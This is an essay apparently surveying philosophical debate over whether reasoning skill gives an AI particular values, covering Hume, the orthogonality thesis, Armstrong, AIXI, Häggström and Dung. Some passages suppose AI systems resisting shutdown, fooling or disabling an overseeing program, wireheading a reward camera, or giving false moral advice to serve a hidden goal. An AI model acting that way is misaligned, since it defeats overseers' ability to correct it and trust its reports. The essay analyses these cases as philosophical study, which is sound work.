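# Does skill at reasoning about consequences give an AI system particular values?

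## The question, and what "consequence-based reasoning" and "values" mean

An agent that reasons about consequences predicts the result of each available action and takes the action whose predicted result it rates highest. A chess program does this when it selects a move, as does a person choosing a train. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether skill at this kind of reasoning determines which results the agent rates highly. Some think a sufficiently skilled reasoner would come to understand what is right and then do it. Others think skill only makes an agent better at achieving the goals it already has. It is also possible that skill doesn't determine an agent's values in principle, but that the methods people use to build capable machines make some values more likely than others. The dispute has roots in eighteenth-century moral philosophy. Researchers can now test parts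 of it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Forecast, standard and search

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, analyzes the reasoning of an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Most people who think about such a machine expect it to improve its own intelligence if it can. That expectation assumes that the machine can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, that it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself and fewer if it doesn't, that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and that it acts on the ranking.

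Whether the goal is paperclips or something else, consequence-based reasoning has three parts: a forecast of what would follow from each action, a standard that scores the results, and a search for the action with the best score. The search need not run through every action in turn. It can start from the desired result and work backwards to a first step.

Because forecasts are uncertain, a mere ranking of outcomes is too little to act on. Suppose an agent prefers ten paperclips to two, and two to none, and must choose between a certain two and a coin toss between ten and none. The ranking does not settle the choice. If each paperclip is worth one point, the coin toss is worth five on average and the agent should take it. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of choice under uncertainty, generalises this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational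 Choice* gives its slogan as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. In symbols:

choose the action *a* with the largest value of Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score, or "utility". Σₒ adds up the products over all the outcomes. *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, describes the same sum, in which each outcome's utility is weighted by its probability. P is the forecast, U is the standard, and finding the action with the largest total is the search.

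The formula doesn't restrict which outcomes U can rate highly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the theory a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which values are appropriate.

### Two agents who agree on every fact

Two agents can make the same forecasts and still choose differently. Suppose both expect action A to yield 10 paperclips and help nobody, and action B to yield 2 paperclips and help 5 people. An agent that scores outcomes by the number of paperclips chooses A, and one that scores them by the number of people helped chooses B.

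New facts can still change what each agent does. Suppose both learn that action A works only one time in ten and otherwise produces nothing. A's expected yield drops to 1 paperclip, below the 2 from B, so the paperclip agent switches to B, which helps five people. It still judges actions by how many paperclips they produce, but an observer who saw only the choice might well think it was being kind.

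Mixed standards are even harder to infer from an agent's choices. Suppose a third agent gives one point per paperclip and *w* points per person helped. In the original version of the example, A scores 10 and B scores 2 + 5*w*, so the agent picks B whenever *w* is above 1.6. An observer who sees it pick B learns that *w* is at least 1.6, but little else. Anyone who tries to infer a machine's values from its choices faces this problem.

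"Values" here means the standard, whatever it happens to reward. The word is broader than in everyday speech, where it usually means moral convictions; counting paperclips is a value in this sense. It helps to separate final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Nobody goes to the airport out of love for airports, as Arbital points out; they go so as to be in Oxford later. Instrumental goals come and go with the forecast. The final goal is what U scores. (Some writers doubt that forecast and standard stay separate once an agent's understanding of the world changes a great deal.)

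"Skill" also needs a careful definition. In *The Superintelligent Will*, which shaped much of the later debate, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This includes forecasting and search but not the standard for judging outcomes, so some of the independence between intelligence and goals follows from the definition.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that no definition of machine intelligence is this neutral, because somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as intelligent. Their examples include OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work". The objection has little force against the formula, which works for any U. It has more force against tests of competence, because developers who select systems for high marks on tasks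 that people value are selecting for more than skill at prediction.

### Planning by consequences is not utilitarianism

Writers on AI often call an agent that plans in this way a "consequentialist", which can cause confusion because the word also describes a family of moral theories. In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains. The classic version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. They held that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as great a balance of good over bad, for everyone together, as any other act open to the agent. The entry splits that theory into eleven separate claims, including that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves and that a benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit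 to any other.

The planning formula contains none of this. A paperclip machine plans by consequences and gives no weight to anyone's pleasure or pain. Even within ethics, judging acts by their consequences alone determines very little about what to value. The entry mentions the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, and counts it as a form of consequentialism.

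An agent can plan by consequences without being a utilitarian, as a standard thought experiment shows. Five patients will die without organ transplants, and a surgeon could save them by secretly killing a sixth, who is in hospital for routine tests. Given suitable details, classic utilitarianism requires the killing. An agent that merely plans by consequences might or might not do it. If its U includes a large enough penalty for killings it commits itself, it will forecast the same outcomes as the utilitarian but leave the sixth patient alone.

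Someone can also hold utilitarian values without reasoning about consequences before each decision. Most utilitarians use total good to judge whether an act was right, but do not recommend it as a method for making decisions. Bentham did not expect anyone to do his calculation before every moral judgement. The encyclopedia compares this to golf, where shots obey the laws of physics although no golfer works out the forces before swinging. So a language model that approves of the transplant has given a utilitarian judgement, but that judgement does not show how the model chooses its own actions.

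### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

A swindler who sells worthless bonds to pensioners can predict accurately that they will lose their savings. He can also know that this is wrong, or at least that everyone would say so, and hide the fraud for that reason, yet have no inclination to stop. He can predict consequences and has moral knowledge, the ability to tell what is right or what people judge to be right. But he lacks moral motivation, and his skill at prediction helps him defraud people more effectively.

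David Hume gave the classic argument that such a gap is always possible. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market; the arithmetic alone doesn't motivate him. People use reason to discover which causes have which effects, but the discovery doesn't motivate someone who is indifferent to both. This is why Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He counted calm feelings, such as benevolence and kindness to children, among the passions, and thought people easily mistake them for reason because they cause little emotional disturbance.

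He did accept that reason can redirect desire in two ways. I may want a fruit until someone convinces me that it tastes bad, or I may drop a plan when I learn that it will not work. In the terms used above, both are corrections to P.

Francis Hutcheson, writing shortly before Hume, proposed that people care about right and wrong because all humans have a moral sense, by which "we perceive virtue or vice in ourselves, and others" (quoted in Mattey, *Notes on Hume's Treatise*). Hume took up the idea in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*. He held that to find a character virtuous is to feel a particular kind of satisfaction in contemplating it, apart from one's own interest, and to find it vicious is to feel a particular unease. He thought no nation or person had ever been wholly without such feelings.

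But Hume did not extend them to every possible mind. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He argued that only experience teaches what influences what, so nobody can prove in advance that the principles of right and wrong would move every rational being. By that argument, we have to observe machines to find out whether those principles move them.

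Hume's claim that a belief needs the help of a desire to motivate action is probably still the dominant view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). Its defenders argue that no single state could be both a belief and a desire, because a belief ought to change when the facts contradict it, while a desire can properly persist when the world is not as one wants.

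Opponents such as Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau reply that moral belief can move people by itself. Shafer-Landau's example is a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school because of that belief, and discovers over a summer that she loves carpentry. Humeans answer that she enrolled because of some other desire, perhaps for prestige or to please her parents. Examples like this settle little, because Humeans can explain nearly any action afterwards by proposing a hidden desire.

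Philosophers also disagree about whether a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. Internalists say it does. Michael Smith, an internalist, points out that people's motives reliably change when their moral judgements do. For example, if an anti-abortion protester becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, she will stop joining the protests, provided she is a good and strong-willed person. Externalists say the link is real but depends on a further desire, such as the desire to be moral, which most people have but some may lack.

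The test case is the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but is not motivated by them at all. Externalists think such a person is conceivable. Internalists reply that he does not understand the moral concepts or is insincere, and that by "wrong" he means only what other people call wrong.

Adina Roskies looked for amoralists among patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason about moral questions at a normal level and agree with other people's verdicts, but they often don't act on those verdicts, and they lack the usual bodily response to emotionally charged stimuli. Her critics dispute whether the patients really lack moral motivation and whether they make genuine moral judgements.

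The two camps disagree less than they seem to about a machine that predicts human moral verdicts perfectly and ignores them. An externalist will say that it knows what is right but is not motivated to do it. An internalist can say that it has no moral judgements of its own, only accurate beliefs about ours. On both accounts, its accurate predictions do not make it safe. Contemporary internalists also accept that a stronger desire can override the motivation that comes with a moral judgement.

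### Three claims that are easy to run together

The possibility claim is that a highly competent agent can have any goal. Its best-known form is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. The tendency claim is that the training that produces competence also tends to produce certain values. The motivation claim is that knowing what is right motivates an agent to do it.

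The possibility claim and the tendency claim can both be true. Someone raised in Peru can speak perfect Finnish, yet most fluent Finnish speakers grew up in Finland and have much else in common. Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goal may not be easy to build in practice. Experiments on existing systems therefore bear mostly on the tendency claim. A hundred capable models with the same values would be strong evidence about how developers train models, but would not settle whether someone could build another with different values. The motivation claim conflicts with the possibility claim only in a strong form, on which any sufficiently able agent would acquire moral knowledge and that knowledge would outweigh its other goals.

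How a language model is trained matters for the tendency claim. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings, and train it to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of human text. After this stage, called pretraining, the system can continue a sermon or a ransom note about equally well. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or a program score them, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, by rewarding long chains of written steps that end in a correct answer.

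A model can acquire values at any of these stages, through the text, the examples or the scores, and it acquires its competence at the same stages. A company that trains a model to solve harder problems will usually also train it to be polite and to refuse dangerous requests. So if more capable models are kinder, the reason may be this additional training rather than their capability.

A high score also doesn't show that a model forecasts anything. As Arbital observes, a program trained by reinforcement learning to play the video game Pong may have no internal picture of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may simply repeat what won before. Natural selection produced spiders' webs without forecasting either, and its results look much like planning while the environment holds steady. But when the environment changed because humans began to use birth control, natural selection did not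 immediately adjust.

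## The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom used it, along with machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate decimal places of pi for ever, to argue against picturing artificial minds as people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and they would be close neighbours among all possible minds. Even an alien would probably want food and safety if it had evolved, and might resent free-riders if it came from a social species, but a machine need not care about any of these things.

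### Any goal, any level of skill

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting and planning, and he argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, a route planner that finds the shortest road to Leeds could be changed slightly to find the road with the most bakeries, and it would be no worse at finding roads. Bostrom concludes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could in principle exist.

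One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a clever enough agent would form beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. Hume's theory answers this objection, because it holds that beliefs move people to act only with the help of a desire. But some philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

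One reply is that an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. A machine might be moved somewhat by its belief that killing is wrong, but if its desire to make paperclips were a hundred times stronger, it would still make them. This reply works if moral belief supplies only some motivation, but not if full moral understanding silences every competing desire.

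A highly intelligent agent may also lack the beliefs that would motivate it to act morally. It could predict exactly what people will call wrong without believing that anything is wrong. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts to discover, may doubt that a superb reasoner could miss them.

The remaining reason is that someone might build a system so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire. A theory about how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it. I find this the weakest of the three reasons, because it supports the thesis only if the builders could make such a system pursue any goal they chose, which is nearly what the thesis claims.

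Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, but not at all about those that will fall on a Tuesday. On Monday he will choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about the agony, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man might still be excellent at predicting and planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, even if a fully rational agent would have to understand moral facts and obey them, a powerful planner might lack whatever faculty that requires.

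Parfit's man plans well for what he wants at each moment, but over the week his plans conflict. On Monday he would pay a pound to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if it would hurt more on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay another pound to move it back to the less painful day. A machine that always wants paperclips doesn't have this conflict, so it suits Bostrom's purpose better.

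Bostrom attaches some caveats to the thesis. Complex goals take up memory, so a very simple system may be unable to hold them. A goal must also connect to the agent's decision-making, which takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes, in a footnote on logical possibility, that an agent that could exist may still be very hard to build.

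Bostrom thinks machines can be predictable even if the thesis is true. If designers succeed in giving a machine a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. A digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. He calls this instrumental convergence.

### From an ideal agent to one that people could build

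Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. In 2013 his Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong gave a longer argument in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because an agent whose goal is to be much less efficient cannot remain efficient, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function at all. Leaving out such cases, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He says his arguments make this more likely for machines that people could build, but do not prove it. For those machines, he sets out to prove only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals.

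The first step concerns what can exist in theory, and starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and explained it at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI receives observations and numerical rewards. It assumes nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program could generate them. It considers every program that fits what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra binary digit. So a program 12 digits long counts a quarter as much as one of 10. It then picks a plan, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible series of observations:

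choose the plan *p* with the largest value of Σₘ w(*m*) × R(*m*, *p*)

Here *m* is a program that might be generating the observations, w(*m*) is its weight, and R(*m*, *p*) is the agent's expected total reward from following *p* if *m* is the true program. This is expected utility again, with the weighted programs as the forecast and total reward as the standard.

AIXI uses the same method whatever its rewards are for, so it will plan equally hard whether someone rewards it for every paperclip or for every hungry person fed. Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent there is, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis seems true at this extreme.

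Later work has weakened AIXI's claim to be the best agent. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the weights do too. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two choices of language that make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also proves that AIXI's measured intelligence can be close to the minimum when the measure uses different weights from AIXI's own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration, in which the agent tries things partly to learn from them, can ease the problem. These results do little harm to Armstrong's argument, because a bad choice of language does not handicap agents that want paperclips more than agents with other goals.

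The limit on AIXI's goals is more serious, because AIXI pursues only rewards. If its rewards came from a camera that counted paperclips, it would do just as well by holding a picture of paperclips in front of the lens. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the thesis but accepts that a computable variant of AIXI can only care about its own sensory data, and that making it care about creating diamonds in the world would not be easy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists, but the theory still describes the agent's life as a history of actions and perceptions. The mathematics therefore supports a huge range of goals about what the agent perceives, but a further argument is needed to show that it could have goals about the outside world.

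AIXI is also impossible to build, since no computer can carry out the calculation. To reach agents that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G, which designs the most effective machine for G that could run in our world. He takes that machine to be the intelligent real-world agent he is looking for. But if odd goals handicapped real machines, even the most effective machine for an odd goal might not be very effective.

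His better argument is a list of what anyone who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that no pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G, and that a rich human society highly motivated to achieve G could not do so. That is very hard to believe about paperclips. However, a society that makes paperclips under threat doesn't want them for their own sake, and one could still suspect that this matters.

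The second step is about machines of roughly human ability. If a machine has an explicit utility function, its programmers can replace that function with another. For other designs, Armstrong appeals to the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He argues that we could build a machine with any goal a person has ever had, most obviously by copying that person's brain.

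Armstrong extends the argument beyond human goals by imagining a machine that contains two programs. The first program's overriding goal is survival, and the second erases it unless it makes progress towards some measurable target, such as producing more paperclips. Similarly, people at gunpoint will work hard at tasks they care nothing about, without being any less intelligent. On Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so the combined machine counts as having paperclips as its goal. But the first program has a strong incentive to fool or disable the second, which Armstrong says need not be particularly intelligent. The more capable the first program is, the less confident we can be that the machine as a whole has paperclips as its goal.

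The third step extends the claim to superintelligence. Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable here, because the process that produces a superintelligence might be able to reach only certain goals. He calls it incompleteness if large classes of goals are out of reach, and convergence if all superintelligences end up with one of a small set of goals. He repeats an online commenter's question against convergence: how good would a chess computer have to be before it started feeding the hungry? He also argues that designers who wanted a particular goal would try to stop their machine's goals from drifting, so convergence would require all such attempts to fail, even when the designers knew of the danger. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

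Armstrong then introduces the Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level machine with goal G. The machine would query the Oracle about the outcome of each option and choose the best one for G. Armstrong says the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis would therefore have to deny that Oracles are possible.

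Armstrong's Oracle argument works better for forecasting than for search. The Oracle he describes evaluates only the options that the human-level machine thinks of, and much of the skill in planning is thinking of good options. The machine could instead ask which of all possible plans would produce the most paperclips. But an Oracle that could answer that could already search for plans to achieve any goal, and a critic of the thesis can doubt that such an Oracle is possible. The critic would still have the awkward task of explaining why a system that can find the best plan for feeding people should lose that ability when someone asks it about paperclips.

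### What an odd goal costs

Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak form claims only that, for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, an agent that pursues it could exist. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that any difficulty in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself.

He explains the strong form by imagining that aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and we wouldn't forget to eat. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well as we would for the money. An agent's failure at a goal that is impossible for everyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, is no evidence against the thesis,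 since we couldn't do it for any payment either.

The weak form could be true and the strong form false if wanting paperclips made an AI worse at reasoning. Suppose a paperclip maximiser keeps working only if something stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that this also makes it worse at examining and improving its own reasoning. Paperclip maximisers would then exist, so the weak form would be true, but a superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not have this flaw and could outthink them. Yudkowsky accepts that this would refute the strong form.

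He thinks it unlikely, because the questions a maximiser has to answer are factual: how many paperclips would this plan produce, and which plan would produce many? An agent can answer them without asking whether paperclips are worth having. It doesn't need curiosity for its own sake either, as long as it understands that learning physics will help it make paperclips later. He also cites mathematical designs for agents that can reflect on themselves and keep whatever utility function their designers choose. As of early 2017, though, the computing time these designs needed grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential, which is far too fast for any practical machine. The designs therefore don't show how much an odd goal would hamper a machine that someone could run.

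The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the strong form in the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an older version of the same article. Yudkowsky suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, under which any gap in efficiency must shrink towards zero as the agents become more sophisticated. But he thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency.

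Christiano suggested several ways the strong form of the orthogonality thesis could fail. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes and have to work constantly to stop them from multiplying for their own benefit. An agent that wanted only to spread its influence could save some of that effort. Agents with complicated goals might also need more storage and internal communication to keep their behaviour consistent with them.

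Small handicaps of this kind would not decide the future. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and chance typically doubles or halves each one's productivity. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. But he thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to carry a handicap. If he is right, people who hope that the orthogonality thesis is false may be hoping for something that would put human values at a disadvantage.

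### From "possible" to "likely"

A common complaint about the orthogonality thesis is that its defenders argue for the possibility claim and then talk as if they had established the tendency claim. Readers come away thinking that a superintelligence with terrible goals is likely, when the argument shows only that one is possible. One commenter on Arbital called the thesis "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they try to draw conclusions from it.

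The complaint has some basis in the texts. "Orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics, so a reader may take the thesis to mean that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible, or that the goals of intelligent agents will in fact vary enormously. His conclusion that we "cannot rely on the agent being moral" sounds like a judgement about real machines, although most of his arguments are about what could exist.

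Bostrom goes further in one sentence, writing that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is a claim about tendency, and he doesn't argue for it there. It is plausible for a program whose goal someone writes by hand, since "count the grains" is much shorter than a description of everything people care about. It is less obviously true of a language model, which learns from human writing before anyone tries to give it a goal.

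Defenders reply that the thesis is meant to rebut a specific belief. *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, opens with a note that the draft opposes the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. According to the note, the draft will have succeeded if people who hold that belief have to start arguing for it. In the published version, Armstrong writes that real designers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky also denies that the thesis predicts what anyone will build. He uses it to support two modest conclusions, that people could build a nice AI and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice anyway.

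I think this reply defends the thesis but not every use of it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument for danger from AI. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction). If "poses a risk" means only that nobody has ruled out disaster, these premises are nearly enough to support the conclusion. If it means that disaster has a substantial probability, the argument also needs a premise about which goals developers are likely to produce, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't supply one.

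Critics can make the same mistake in the other direction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, arguing that intelligence produced by evolution is "inherently value-laden" because living things learn whatever helps them stay alive and thrive. This is a good reason to expect certain values in evolved minds, and Bostrom says much the same about aliens. But it would count against the orthogonality thesis only if intelligence could not arise without evolution or a very similar process.

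### How much the definition settles

Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out the standard by which an agent judges outcomes, so the idea of a brilliant planner with a silly goal is not contradictory. Someone who replies that such a planner isn't really intelligent is using the word in another sense. Yudkowsky observes that a stricter definition of intelligence would not make a paperclip maximiser any less powerful.

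But something can be described consistently and still be impossible. Strength and body weight are defined separately, for example, yet nobody who weighs forty kilos can lift a car. Arbital raises a similar worry about one popular argument for the thesis, which holds that the space of possible minds is so vast that some of them must want paperclips. The same reasoning implies that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, but those minds might be weak or limited in how intelligent they could become. To a sceptic, the size of the space therefore supports at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. The weak form needs an argument like Armstrong's, and the strong form needs evidence about how much harder some goals make it to build an intelligent agent.

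Müller and Cannon also argue that the definition obscures a shift between two meanings of intelligence. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. But they argue that the fear of losing control of AI concerns general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do, including asking whether a goal is worth having. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

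The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think about its goal, but would need some criterion for judging it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its goal is still to maximise paperclips while it considers this, so it will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and will usually keep the one it has. In exceptional cases it would switch. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal to protecting ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal, because that would lead to more paperclips.

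The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

That is correct, given what "final goal" means, but it makes the stability of the paperclip maximiser largely a matter of definition. Suppose engineers trained a machine that made paperclips for ten years and then switched to conservation. Häggström could say that it had never been a paperclip maximiser, but the engineers would still have been wrong about what it would do. They can't use the definition to work out in advance which kind of machine they have built. Häggström regards it as an open question how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals,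 and suggests that the answer may depend on how people design it.

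## A superintelligence that discovers moral truths

Häggström's paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips. But there may be another standard for it to find. Perhaps killing people to make paperclips is wrong whatever anyone thinks, just as 91 is divisible by 7, and a clever enough machine would work this out and stop.

The machine in this argument is a superintelligence. In 2003, Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined that as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. If people can reason well or badly about ethics, a superintelligence would do it better than any of them. The hopeful argument then runs as follows:

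1. There are moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Grasping a moral truth moves an agent to act on it.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would act well.

### Who accepts the premises

Premise 1 is moral realism. The philosopher Leonard Dung rejects the hopeful argument in his 2024 paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, but he cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers to show that the argument's premises are respectable. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Häggström is highly sceptical of realism, but says this doesn't stop him arguing about ethics nearly every day. He cites Simon Blackburn, an anti-realist who is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies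 is wrong.

Sceptics about moral knowledge deny premise 2. The survey did not ask about them, and Dung thinks they play only a minor part in current debates. Some writers make the stronger claim that reason alone leads to particular moral rules. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mention Waser, who suggested in 2008 that AI systems under mild constraints would converge on certain moral systems. He relied on a principle, associated with the philosopher Alan Gewirth, that an agent can be logically consistent only if it respects other agents' basic rights.

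Premise 3 is a form of internalism. Socrates held something like it when he argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Nagel and Shafer-Landau defend modern versions. Hume and the externalists deny it. In the survey, 41% of metaethicists leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If opinions about realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

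### Moral skill without moral goals

Another case for optimism does not need all three premises. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 2020 that learning how the world works and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. As evidence, he pointed to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without also damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his proposal is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, but it implies that an immoral one would be unlikely.

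Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals and leaves open how closely intelligence is tied to moral reasoning. A superintelligence whose only final goal was to make paperclips might write the best ethics papers in the world and answer every question about what it ought to do, but it would have no motive to follow its answers.

Bostrom took much the same view in 2003. He wrote that a superintelligence would answer moral questions more accurately than humans, so far as reasoning and evidence can answer them. People could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories and had thought about it for a very long time. But its designers would have to choose its top-level goal, and he considered that choice critical. The advice is useful only if the machine's goal leads it to answer honestly, and a paperclip maximiser that understood ethics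 perfectly might serve its goal better by giving a false answer.

Bostrom also argued that a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately become unfriendly, because someone who plans to become your enemy isn't your friend now. This argument applies to a machine with a definite, explicit top goal. Bostrom said it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal, and he recommended building machines with an explicit one. Developers of language models have not followed that advice, since nobody writes down a goal for the network to keep. His argument therefore gives less reason to expect a language model's goals to stay the same, whether they are good or bad.

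Whether Dung's reply to Railton succeeds depends on what Railton means by a capacity to be "appropriately responsive" to ethically relevant features. A con artist responds to an old woman's loneliness by quickly noticing it and using it, while her daughter responds by visiting more often. If Railton means the con artist's kind of responsiveness, Dung has answered him. If he means the daughter's, he is already talking about motivation, and the question is whether a system could learn to understand people without acquiring any concern for them. That depends on how learning works, and distinguishing skill from goals doesn't settle it.

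People do change their deepest aims after thinking about them, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might not. The first is that human final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up by reasoning. But this explanation makes human goals stable only by excluding most of the aims people revise, including their religion, their politics and their ideas of a good life. A machine with equally basic drives might revise its other aims just as much. Dung's second explanation is that humans and AI systems are very different, and that training sets an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning.

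### What it takes to grasp a moral truth

Dung then turns to the numbered argument, in a version he takes from earlier work by Häggström. Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many also think that other desires can defeat this motivation. On any of these views, the argument fails. For the sake of argument, Dung grants the strongest view, that an agent who sincerely judges that it ought to do something is always motivated to do it.

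Dung argues that even strong internalism gives no protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what effect such judgements will have. Internalists would say that a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but has no inclination to follow it is an amoralist whose judgements aren't genuine. They would say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

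His point shows that "grasp" is ambiguous. If grasping a moral truth means being able to give and defend the right answer, then a superintelligence very plausibly could grasp it, but the professor shows that this need not move anyone. If grasping it includes being moved, premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 2 becomes the claim that enough intelligence brings moral motivation, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

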